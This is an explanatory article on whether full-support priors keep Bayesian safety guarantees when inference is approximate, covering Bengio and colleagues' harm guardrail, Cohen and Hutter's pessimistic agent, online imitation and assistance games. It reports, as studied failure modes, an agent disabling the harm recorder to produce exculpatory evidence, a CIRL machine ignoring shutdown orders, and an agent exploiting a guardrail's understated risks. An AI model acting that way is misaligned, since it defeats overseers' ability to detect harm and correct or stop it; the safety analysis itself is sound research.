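# Do Full-Support Priors Keep AI Safe When Bayesian Inference Is Only Approximate?

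## What does it mean for a prior to have full support?

In Bayesian inference, a system assigns a probability to each of a set of competing hypotheses and revises those probabilities as it observes data. The starting probabilities are called the prior. A prior has full support when it rules out none of the hypotheses under consideration. Several proposals for safe AI depend on this property, because their proofs that a Bayesian system will avoid harm assume that its prior gives some weight to the true hypothesis. However, no computer can perform exact inference over a broad class of hypotheses, and the approximations used instead may drop hypotheses that the prior included.

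### Bayes' rule and the weight of zero

A hypothesis, written h, is a complete probabilistic account of how the data arise. Given h, every possible data set D has a definite probability P(D | h), which statisticians call the likelihood of h. The true hypothesis, h*, is the one that generates the data. Bayes' rule turns the prior P(h) into the posterior P(h | D), the probability of h after the data:

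P(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) · P(D | h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the class, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

A gambler considers three hypotheses about a coin: it lands heads half the time, three quarters of the time, or always. The gambler assigns them prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. The likelihoods are about 0.001, 0.056 and 1, and multiplying them by the priors gives 0.0006, 0.0225 and 0. Dividing by the sum gives posteriors of 2.5% for the fair coin, 97.5% for the three-quarters coin and zero for "always heads", although that hypothesis fits the data best by far. Its posterior would still be zero after ten thousand more heads, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

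If the gambler had moved 0.001 of prior probability from the three-quarters coin to "always heads", that hypothesis would have had a probability of 4% after ten heads, 44% after twenty and 99.6% after forty. It would have become the most probable hypothesis at the 21st head, or at the 45th with a prior of one in a million. A small prior therefore delays learning only a little, while no number of heads can raise a prior of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley concluded that we should reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

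### From lists of hypotheses to neighbourhoods

It is easy to obey Cromwell's rule for a countable class, one whose members can be listed. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down the list are all positive and sum to one. Full support then means that P(h) is above zero for every h, which may be called pointwise support. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives its safety bounds in this setting.

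No prior can have pointwise support on an uncountable class, meaning positive probability on every member. For example, a coin's bias can be any number from 0 to 1, and no list, even an infinite one, contains all of these numbers. At most ten biases can have probability 1/10 or more, since eleven would push the total past one. At most a hundred can have probability 1/100 or more, and so on. Every bias with positive probability is counted at some stage, and each stage adds only finitely many. The biases with positive probability can therefore be listed, and all the others have probability zero.

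For a continuous quantity such as a coin's bias, support has to be defined by regions instead of single points. A uniform prior gives probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.7, so under a literal reading of Cromwell's rule, nobody could learn that the bias is 0.7. But the same prior gives probability 0.02 to the interval from 0.69 to 0.71, and as tosses accumulate, the posterior can concentrate on ever narrower intervals around 0.7. A prior has topological support when it gives positive probability to every open neighbourhood of every hypothesis, which means that the set of hypotheses within any distance of it, however small, has positive probability.

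How much full topological support guarantees depends on which distributions count as close. Under the weak topology, the usual choice, two distributions are close if they give nearly the same averages for bounded continuous functions of the data. The Dirichlet process, a popular prior over distributions, shows how loose this standard is. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) explains that every distribution drawn from it is discrete, with all its mass on separate points, yet the draws come arbitrarily close in the weak sense to any distribution on the line. Such a prior can therefore have full topological support while giving probability zero to the set of all continuous distributions, including the normal distributions.

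### Total variation and the two KL divergences

A third kind of support uses a stricter measure of nearness, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is best to define it beside total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions P and q over the same discrete possibilities,

KL(P || q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / q(x) )

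and swapping P and q generally gives a different number. When P is an exact posterior and q an approximation to it, KL(P || q) is the forward divergence and KL(q || P) the reverse.

Suppose the posterior gives 0.99 to one hypothesis and 0.01 to another, and the approximation gives them 1 and 0. The total variation distance is 0.01, and the reverse KL divergence is log(1/0.99), also about 0.01 with natural logarithms. The forward KL divergence is infinite because it contains the term 0.01 · log(0.01/0). The first two measures are therefore small even if the approximation has removed the only hypothesis under which some action would be a disaster. Forward KL can also be small when the approximation keeps that hypothesis but gives it far too little probability. If the approximation gives it one in a million, ten thousand times too little, forward KL is about 0.08.

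Each hypothesis is a distribution over data, so the same formula can compare two hypotheses. For example, the numbers above could describe a coin that lands tails with probability 1/100 under h* and never under h. KL(h* || h) is then infinite, and the first tails permanently reduces the likelihood of h to zero. When the divergence is finite and observations are independent, the log-likelihood ratio of h* to h grows on average by KL(h* || h) per observation under h*, so a larger divergence means that evidence against h accumulates faster.

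A prior has KL support at h* when, for every ε > 0, it gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses h with KL(h* || h) < ε. This is a stronger condition than topological support. For example, if h matches h* except that it rules out an outcome to which h* gives probability one in a million, then h is within a millionth of h* in total variation, but KL(h* || h) is infinite.

### The theorems of Doob and Schwartz

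A designer hopes that full support will ensure consistency, meaning that as data accumulate, the posterior weight on any neighbourhood of h*, however small, tends to one. Joseph Doob proved the first general theorem in 1949. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) states it for independent draws from one distribution, spaces that satisfy mild technical conditions, and any prior. The posterior is then consistent at every hypothesis outside some set to which the prior gives probability zero. Under the prior, the posterior average of any bounded quantity is a martingale (its expected next value equals its present one), and bounded martingales converge. By the law of large numbers, an infinite sequence of data identifies the hypothesis that produced it, so the limit must be the quantity's value under that hypothesis.

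With pointwise support on a countable class, Doob's theorem holds for every hypothesis in the class. The theorem allows exceptions only on a set of prior probability zero, and every hypothesis has positive probability, so that set is empty. Bengio and colleagues use this step to show that the posterior converges to h*, assuming that observations are independent and that no two hypotheses amount to the same distribution. They warn that this step fails for uncountable classes.

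There the exceptional set can be large, and the theorem gives no way to tell whether h* lies in it. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) repeats a standing criticism that the theorem holds even for a prior with all its mass on a single point, which is inconsistent everywhere else. Someone who believes that h* was drawn from the prior can dismiss this criticism, because they assign the bad cases probability zero. The criticism is harder to dismiss for a safety guarantee, because the guarantee concerns one actual world and the designer usually picked the prior for convenience.

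In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz proved that the posterior concentrates in a chosen neighbourhood of a given h* under two conditions. The prior must have KL support at h*, and there must be statistical tests that separate h* from everything outside the neighbourhood, with error probabilities that go to zero as the sample grows. The posterior weight outside the neighbourhood is a fraction. The tests make its numerator shrink exponentially, while KL support keeps its denominator from shrinking at any exponential rate, because the prior always puts some mass on hypotheses whose likelihood falls behind that of h* as slowly as one likes. Kleijn shows that suitable tests always exist for weak neighbourhoods, so KL support is enough in that case.

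KL support is sufficient but not necessary for consistency. In Kleijn's example, the data come from a density on an interval of length one whose position is unknown. Any two positions are infinitely far apart in KL, since each gives positive probability to observations that are impossible under the other, so no prior can meet Schwartz's condition. The posterior still converges to the true position.

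### Priors that converge on the wrong answer

When the data can take only finitely many values, the posterior is consistent at exactly the hypotheses in the prior's topological support, as Freedman (1963) proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*. He also proved that topological support is not enough when the data can take infinitely many values, for example any positive integer. For any h* over infinitely many values and any wrong distribution, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of h* but whose posterior converges to the wrong distribution. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, recall an example in which the data follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4 and the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

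A construction from Freedman's 1965 follow-up paper, which Kleijn goes through, shows the mechanism. The prior puts half its weight on a single wrong distribution Q that gives every integer positive probability. It spreads the other half over distributions that each give at least one integer zero probability. These can be arbitrarily close to h*, because removing a distant integer of tiny probability hardly changes anything, so the prior has full topological support. But h* produces every integer sooner or later, and each time an integer appears, every distribution that gave it zero probability loses all its weight. If the second half of the prior is spread suitably, as Freedman's is, all the weight ends up on Q, because no observation can rule Q out, even though it may describe the data badly.

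Freedman later showed that most pairs of a true distribution and a prior are inconsistent, with "most" used in a topological sense that does not mean probable under anyone's prior. Diaconis and Freedman report the Bayesian reply as "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." Their 1986 paper was partly an answer to this. It took a textbook problem, in which each observation is an unknown centre plus a random error, and used a kind of prior that a practising Bayesian had proposed. This combined a normal prior on the centre with a symmetrized Dirichlet prior, based on the Cauchy curve, on the error distribution. For certain true error densities with three humps, the estimate in large samples lies near a wrong value on one side of the centre about half the time, and near its mirror image the other half. The mean or median of the same data would be close to the centre. Because the observations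 never repeat exactly, the posterior behaves as if the errors followed the Cauchy curve, whose likelihood for these data peaks on both sides of the truth.

Linero's example is simpler still, and he met it in the wild, as a reviewer. An analyst places a Dirichlet process around a prior guess H. Its concentration parameter α measures how many observations the guess is worth, and the analyst, not knowing what to choose, puts a prior on α as well. Now let the data come from a continuous distribution other than H. They contain no ties. Draws from a Dirichlet process with small α would contain many, so the absence of ties counts as evidence for a large α, and a large α pulls the answer toward H. What happens in the limit depends on the tail of the prior on α:

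| Prior on α | Where the posterior settles |
|---|---|
| Half-normal (light tail) | The true distribution |
| Exponential | A fixed mixture of the truth and H |
| Half-Cauchy (heavy tail) | H, the prior guess |

For an exponential prior with rate one, Linero's limiting equation gives H a weight of about 32% in the mixture, and no amount of data reduces that weight. All three priors have full topological support if H does, but none has KL support at the truth, because the KL divergence from a continuous distribution to a discrete draw is infinite.

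Some broad priors are still consistent at every hypothesis, including a class of priors on the integers that Freedman himself described, the tail-free priors. But Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, found that mixing such a prior with a point mass can destroy consistency. Diaconis and Freedman concluded that with many parameters, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". Their theorems are about the limit, but they suspected that the problem would also appear in large finite samples.

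### Why exact inference is infeasible

All of these theorems concern the exact posterior. Computing it means evaluating the sum in Bayes' rule, which has a term for every hypothesis. If each hypothesis consists of 300 yes-or-no choices, the sum has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms. In special cases, algorithms can avoid adding the terms one by one. The standard results for the general case concern belief networks, which are graphs of variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Dagum and Chavez (1993) state in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that no efficient algorithm exists for exact inference in these networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

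Approximate inference is NP-hard too, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (1997), they trace the hardness to networks whose conditional probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero. Efficient approximation is possible when all probabilities stay above a fixed bound, though Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi show in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding the single most probable explanation remains NP-hard under such a bound. A class broad enough to include strict laws, under which some events almost never happen, does not satisfy the bound. These are worst-case results, and many particular posteriors are tractable, but unless P = NP, no efficient method is accurate on every problem.

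Practitioners therefore replace the posterior with an approximate posterior q. Truncation keeps a finite set of hypotheses and divides the probability among them. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior, usually by reverse KL. Markov chain sampling takes a random walk through the hypotheses, designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. Amortised inference trains a neural network to output posterior quantities directly, without a separate inference for each query.

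With any of them, q may give a hypothesis zero weight, or too little to affect a decision, even though the prior supports it. This is support loss. If the system then uses q as the prior for its next batch of data, Cromwell's rule applies to q, and a hypothesis with zero weight stays at zero regardless of the weight the original prior gave it.

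## Which safety guarantees depend on full support, and what exactly do they require?

Several safety proofs use the same argument. A system keeps a posterior over hypotheses, selects those that are still credible, and acts as if the worst of them were true. If the true hypothesis, h*, is among those selected, the real risk is no higher than the system's estimate. The proofs need full support because it gives h* a positive weight at the start, and a theorem about Bayes' rule then limits how far that weight can fall.

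### A guardrail based on the worst credible hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) apply the plan to a guardrail, a check that rejects a proposed action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Each of their hypotheses predicts the data and gives a probability of harm for every action in every context.

The hypotheses are like a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the others can outvote the correct member. But the highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's, so if it is below the threshold, the action is acceptable under the correct theory too.

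A standard Bayesian system would average the estimates instead, weighting each by its posterior probability. Suppose h* has a posterior of 1%, and an action has a 90% chance of causing harm under h* but a 0% chance under every other hypothesis. The average is 0.9%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 5% would allow the action.

The guardrail has to take plausibility into account. A broad class contains hypotheses under which any given action is a disaster, so the maximum harm probability over the whole class would be useless. When observations are independent draws from one distribution, Bengio and colleagues find the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and use its harm probability as the estimate. Once h* is the most probable hypothesis, this estimate is never too low, because a hypothesis with a smaller posterior can match the product for h*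 only if it predicts at least as much harm.

Doob's theorem ensures that h* eventually becomes the most probable hypothesis, but it doesn't bound how long this takes. Until then, the estimated risk can be far too low. Suppose h* has a posterior of 0.01 and predicts harm with probability 0.9, a rival has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.02, and a third hypothesis has the remaining 0.09 and predicts no harm. The product of posterior and harm probability is largest for the rival, at 0.018, compared with 0.009 for h* and 0 for the third hypothesis. The guardrail therefore estimates the risk at 2% when the true risk is 90%.

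The assumption of independent draws also fails for an agent that acts, since its actions change what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues therefore let each hypothesis be a distribution over whole sequences of observations. The posterior probability of h* may then never approach one, even with unlimited data, because another hypothesis could agree with h* about everything the agent will ever observe and disagree about an action it has never tried. The second guarantee therefore relies on a lower bound on the posterior probability of h*, which is a weaker condition than convergence.

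### Why the posterior on the truth has a floor

The proof follows the inverse of the posterior on h*,

W = 1 / P(h* | D)

which grows as h* loses credibility. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by M(z) / P(z | h*), where M(z) is the average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses gave to z, weighted by their current posteriors. Since h* generates the data, z occurs with probability P(z | h*). The expected new value of W is therefore

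Σ P(z | h*) · W · M(z) / P(z | h*) = W · Σ M(z)

where the sum runs over the observations that are possible under h*. The probabilities M(z) add up to at most one, so W does not increase on average. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, and a gambler gives equal prior probability to "fair" and to "heads three quarters of the time". W starts at 2. After heads, the posterior on the fair coin is 0.4 and W is 2.5. After tails, the posterior is two thirds and W is 1.5. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 2. W falls on average only when some hypothesis gives probability to an observation that is impossible under h*, because the sum then leaves out M(z) for that observation.

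Ville's inequality turns this into a statement about all future times. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at W₀ has a probability of at most W₀/λ of ever reaching λ. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share price. If holding a share never makes money on average, the chance that it ever reaches 100 times its starting price is at most 1 in 100. Otherwise a trader could buy it, sell if it reached that price, and profit on average even if the share were worthless in every other case.

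W starts at 1/P(h*), and it is 1/δ times as large when the posterior on h* has fallen to δ times the prior. Hence, for any δ between 0 and 1,

with probability at least 1 − δ, P(h* | D) ≥ δ · P(h*) at every time.

If the prior on h* is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, then with probability at least 99%, the posterior never falls below 1 in 100,000. This lower bound is proportional to the prior, so it is zero if the prior is zero.

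The floor cannot be raised without further assumptions. Bengio and colleagues construct an example with two hypotheses, in which each observation is 0 or 1. The first observation is 1 with probability δ under the true hypothesis h* and with certainty under its rival. After that, both hypotheses predict fair coin tosses. If the first observation is 1, the posterior on h* drops to about δ times its prior, provided that the prior was small. It stays there even under exact inference, because no later observation distinguishes the two hypotheses.

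### How α selects the credible hypotheses

The floor directly implies that the true probability of harm is at most the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ · P(h*). This bound is usually too loose to use. In the three-hypothesis example above, with a prior on h* of 0.01 and δ at 5%, the bound is 0.018/0.0005, or 36, which rules out nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

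Bengio and colleagues get a tighter bound by selecting a set of credible hypotheses with a parameter α between 0 and 1. They rank the hypotheses by posterior probability and go down the list. A hypothesis enters the set if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of all the hypotheses down to and including itself. Suppose the posteriors are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02:

| α | Hypotheses in the credible set |
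|---|---|
| 1 | The first |
| 0.1 | The first two |
| 0.05 | The first three |
| 0.01 | All four |

With α at 0.1, for example, the third hypothesis would need 0.098 (0.1 × 0.98), but it has only 0.08. The guardrail's estimate is the highest harm probability that any hypothesis in the set gives.

The total posterior is never more than one, so the set includes every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α. If α is below δ · P(h*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the floor keeps the posterior of h* above α and h* stays in the set at all times. The highest harm probability in the set is then always at least the harm probability under h*, for every action. In the example where the product rule gave a risk of 2%, the guardrail with α = 0.005 would have given at least 90%.

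A designer cannot calculate the required α because it depends on P(h*), the prior probability of an unknown hypothesis. The designer needs a lower bound on P(h*) instead, and a broad prior makes that bound very small. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (a February 2024 post by Bengio) suggests representing hypotheses as computer programs whose prior probability halves with each additional bit of length. If h* takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior is around 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be smaller still.

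A smaller α also admits more hypotheses. The set is always finite, since each new member increases the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α) and the total cannot exceed one. If the most probable hypothesis has a posterior of 1%, the set has at most about 4,600 members when α is 0.001, and up to 4.6 million when α is one in a million. The guardrail has to check all of them, and one that overestimates the harm is enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple hypotheses may predict harm from harmless actions however much data accumulates, and they list excessive caution as an open problem.

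None of these guarantees protects a system whose prior leaves out h*. The paper's example is a fair coin and a prior split evenly between two coins, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The log of the ratio between the two posteriors follows a random walk, so each posterior comes arbitrarily close to both zero and one infinitely often. Suppose the two coins have a 90% and a 10% chance of heads, and heads is the harmful outcome. For any α above zero, the credible set will contain only the 10% coin infinitely often, and each time the guardrail will report a risk of 10% when the true risk is 50%.

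Support loss has the same effect. If an approximate posterior gives h* no weight, the set built from that posterior leaves out h*. The proof compares exact posteriors with α, so it doesn't cover sets selected in any other way.

### When the record of harm fails

In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, safety depends on a hypothesis that the data never favour. The system learns about harm from records made by people or instruments. Under one hypothesis, the harm variable is 1 when harm has *occurred*, while under another it is 1 when harm has been *recorded* as having occurred. The two hypotheses agree on every other prediction.

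As long as the records are correct, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however many records there are. If the recording process fails, the data follow the second hypothesis, and the first loses weight on average, perhaps by a lot. An agent that learned to disable the recorder would therefore produce evidence for the second hypothesis, under which it had done nothing wrong.

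The credible set can protect against the first such act. As α goes to zero, the probability that the set contains both hypotheses until the recorder fails approaches one. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This requires a prior that gave the first hypothesis some weight and an inference method that has not discarded it, but no evidence that tampering is bad. The second condition is easy to violate. A method that keeps only one hypothesis from each group with the same predictions could keep the wrong one, and no test on past data would reveal the mistake.

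### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulation called the exploding bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. This one has 10 arms, each described by a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent knows. All arms share a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones, and an arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the vector both have a one. Each actual reward is this average plus normal noise with variance one.

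There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden vectors, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over them. It chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher expected reward under its current posterior. If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes, which counts as harm and ends the episode. The limit is set at about the expected value of the best arm's average reward. The agent therefore tends to choose the most dangerous arms, which the designers intended as a small model of a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes also end after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

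They ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of guardrail at several rejection thresholds:

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Probability under the true vector | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Posterior predictive | Average over the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than cheating |
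| Product rule | Harm probability of the vector with the largest posterior × harm | Very cautious, similar to the credible set with a low α |
| Credible set | Highest harm probability in the set chosen by α | Depends strongly on α |

The credible-set guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near zero, so there were few deaths and little reward. It rarely rejected anything when α was near one, and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 10%, the reward lost to early deaths began to exceed the reward gained from the risky arms. For middling values of α, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with both more deaths and less reward.

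Many agents died at a threshold of 10% even with the cheating guardrail, which has perfect information. Bengio and colleagues point out that taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each gives a 93% chance of an explosion. The theorem bounds the harm estimate for each action, so the designer still has to choose a threshold low enough for the whole sequence.

They also checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability, using an agent that chose arms uniformly, with no rejections or deaths. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/P(h*). The prior on the true vector is 1/1,024, so this bound is positive only if α is below about 0.001, and guaranteeing 99% requires an α of about 0.00001. For larger α, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability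 of 50%, a large α usually gave an underestimate. Judging the guardrail by its overall success rate would therefore miss its failures on the actions that mattered most.

The experiment does not test approximation, because a computer can update all 1,024 hypotheses one by one. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes such experiments as toy settings that allow exact Bayesian calculations. The true vector always had positive weight, so all the deaths under the credible-set guardrail came from the choice of α and the threshold, not from support loss.

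### The pessimistic agent and the cautious copy

An earlier proof applies the same idea to the agent's planning. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) learns from rewards between 0 and 1 and keeps a posterior over a countable class of hypotheses about its environment. At each step, it selects the most probable hypotheses until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then finds the lowest expected reward that any of these hypotheses predicts for each possible plan, and chooses the plan for which this lowest value is highest. If β is 0.95, the agent is 95% pessimistic.

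Such an agent would avoid trying anything new, so it has a mentor, for example a human, who can choose an action for it. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

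Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem applies to any event E that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The designers do not need to describe E. Cohen and Hutter write μ for the true hypothesis and w for the prior. They define a second hypothesis, μ_E, which matches μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. This prediction is wrong, but it errs toward pessimism, which is useful for safety.

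Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at its initial value, c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ). The posterior on μ has a floor, by the same argument as before, so the posterior on μ_E has one too. The hypotheses the agent ignores have a total posterior below 1 − β, so μ_E cannot be among them if its posterior is above 1 − β. In that case, any plan that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent will choose a plan with a positive worst-case value, or defer to the mentor if there is none.

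The agent can fail only if the posterior on μ_E falls to 1 − β or lower at some time. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor having chosen the action, is therefore at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

By the definition of c_E, the denominator is w(μ_E), the prior probability of the cautious copy. If that probability is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, β must be at least 0.99999999. The agent then has to consider hypotheses that together cover all but a hundred-millionth of its posterior.

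The prior must include the copy as well as the truth. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by using a class that contains every hypothesis a program can compute within certain time and memory limits. If one program can simulate μ within those limits, and another can recognise E using little enough time and memory, a program that does both also falls within the limits. They note that any class would work if it contains the copy μ_E for every μ in the class and every event E that the designer wants to avoid.

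An approximation therefore has to keep both the true hypothesis, μ, and its copy, μ_E. The copy deters the agent from causing E. If the approximation keeps μ and drops μ_E, it predicts every observation so far just as well as before, but the agent no longer has a reason to avoid E unless another hypothesis supplies one. Cohen and Hutter derive the lower bound on the copy's posterior weight from the lower bound on μ's, and they also need μ in the class to prove that the agent reaches the mentor's level and gradually stops deferring. The copy could not replace μ permanently, because if the mentor caused E, the next positive reward would refute μ_E, and only μ would still describe the world correctly. A designer worried about several kinds of catastrophe also needs a separate copy for each.

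Ordinary methods of simplifying a posterior would tend to discard the copy first. The copy needs extra code to recognise E, and a prior that favours short programs gives it less weight for that extra length. If the code takes 100 bits, c_E is around 10⁻³⁰. The data cannot change this ratio until E happens, so until then the copy stays around 10³⁰ times less probable than the truth.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a low w(μ) is less of a problem than it appears. If the mentor chose the first N actions, the posterior after that period could serve as the new prior, with much more weight on μ. This raises only w(μ), one of the two factors in the denominator. If the mentor avoids E, as a good mentor would, the N actions leave c_E unchanged. Even with nearly all the weight on μ, the bound on failure is no lower than (1 − β)/c_E.

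The theorem exempts actions the mentor chooses, so it relies on the mentor to avoid the catastrophe. But the agent does not simply copy the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which heads earns twice as much as tails and the mentor picks between them by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They also prove that if a program in the class can recognise actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent takes any of them goes to zero as β approaches one.

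### Imitation and assistance

The selection rule based on α comes from a proof about imitation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) consider an imitator that learns to act like a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets. Each hypothesis is a possible demonstrator policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. The proof assumes only that the true policy belongs to a known countable class in which every policy has positive prior weight. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any credible policy gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. The main theorem bounds the probability of any event under the imitator if that event would have been unlikely under the demonstrator, while requests for help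 become rarer.

In a toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to the clients of a travel agency, and its class contains about half a million policies. Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy. They add that programmers will have to estimate this weight, because programmers who knew the demonstrator's policy would not need imitation learning.

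Assistance games depend on support for human preferences rather than for facts about the world. In these games, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are, and it accepts correction because correction is evidence about them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that such a machine should not rule out any human preferences in advance, which is Cromwell's rule applied to values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a machine that does rule some out can fail. In its example, a risky action has a reward of 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values, and a safe action has a reward of 1. In a tenth of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the machine expects the risky action's reward to be 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down, whatever it has learned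 about the person's values, because the true reward function is not among those it considers. The reward is therefore −50 in 5% of games, and nothing the human does can make the average positive. Earlier theorems had shown that such machines deviate from instructions only when this helps on average, but Carey points out that they assume a correct posterior, and he says a wrong prior would cause the same failure. Programming the machine to obey shutdown orders solves the problem in the simplest game, but not when the machine can avoid situations where it would receive the order. To be safe without such a mechanism, the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and Carey considers Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values "quite intractable".

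### What the authors say about computing the posterior

Bengio and colleagues present their theorems as a starting point and list estimating the posterior among the open problems. They favour amortised inference, possibly combined with Markov chain sampling, and cite results for causal graphs and language models as signs that it is feasible. The guardrail must also approximate the credible set, which they describe as "much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone", and search it for the most alarming hypothesis whenever the agent proposes an action. A hypothesis that explains all the data will generally be too large to handle, so they would like bounds that work with partial explanations. Such bounds might also remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to a complete, correct model.

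They list approximation error separately, asking how a designer could correct conservatively for a learned estimator's mistakes and how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to exploit them. Knowing the estimator's average error rate would not answer the second question, because a reward-seeking agent may be drawn to exactly the actions whose risk the estimator understates.

Bengio writes that with more computing power, estimators can converge to the true posterior without unlimited data, so safety could improve as AI systems become more powerful. But this claim is about a limit, and the theorems require h* and any cautious copies to be in the set at the time of each decision.

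Bengio's earlier post describes three kinds of error in an approximate posterior. It can include implausible hypotheses, get the probabilities of the right hypotheses slightly wrong, or miss plausible hypotheses altogether. The first error mostly makes the system too cautious, and further training can reduce the second. Bengio calls missing hypotheses "the really serious danger", because they can make the system confidently wrong about harm. They are also hard to find by sampling, because the network almost never produces a hypothesis to which it gives a tiny probability. He suggests searching more widely during training and covering every theory in the human literature, so that the network misses only theories that people have missed too. Even if this worked, it would not obviously cover the cautious copies in Cohen and Hutter's proof, because nobody would publish them as theories of the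 world.

Cohen and Hutter accept that their ideal agent is intractable, but they give an algorithm that approximates it as closely as a designer wishes. The algorithm goes through the hypotheses in order of prior probability until it can be sure that no unchecked one belongs in the set, then plans by examining every possible history up to a time horizon. They say that this is tractable only for very simple classes. For richer classes, they hope that approximations of pessimism will preserve the results "in practice, or perhaps even in theory", and that better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning will also benefit their agent. They do not say which properties a heuristic would need, but their proof implies one: it must not discard a hypothesis whose predictions have so far been identical to those of a far more probable one.

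## How accurate must an approximation be to keep the guarantee?

Total variation distance and reverse KL divergence add up errors over all hypotheses, so both can be small even when an approximate posterior q assigns zero probability to the one hypothesis that predicts a disaster.

### How the usual measures treat a rare hypothesis

Suppose three hypotheses have exact posteriors of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and a proposed action is dangerous only under the third, h*. The table compares four approximations. When an approximation lowers the probability of h*, it divides the difference between the other two hypotheses in proportion to their exact posteriors.

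| Approximation | Total variation | Reverse KL | Forward KL | q(h*) ÷ exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops h* | 0.001 | 0.001 | Infinite | 0 |
| Reduces h* to one in a million | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Halves h* | 0.0005 | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| Leaves h* alone but moves 0.1 from the first hypothesis to the second | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

A guardrail that builds its credible set from q with α at 0.0001 keeps h* if q halves the probability of h* or leaves it unchanged, and loses h* otherwise. Moving 0.1 of probability between the two leading hypotheses is harmless here, yet it produces a total variation distance 100 times larger than dropping h* does. Even forward KL is more than three times larger for this change than for reducing the probability of h* to one in a million.

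An approximation within total variation distance ε of the posterior can assign zero probability to any hypothesis, or group of hypotheses, whose total posterior probability is below ε. Removing a group with total probability p from the posterior gives a reverse KL divergence of −log(1 − p), which is about p when p is small.

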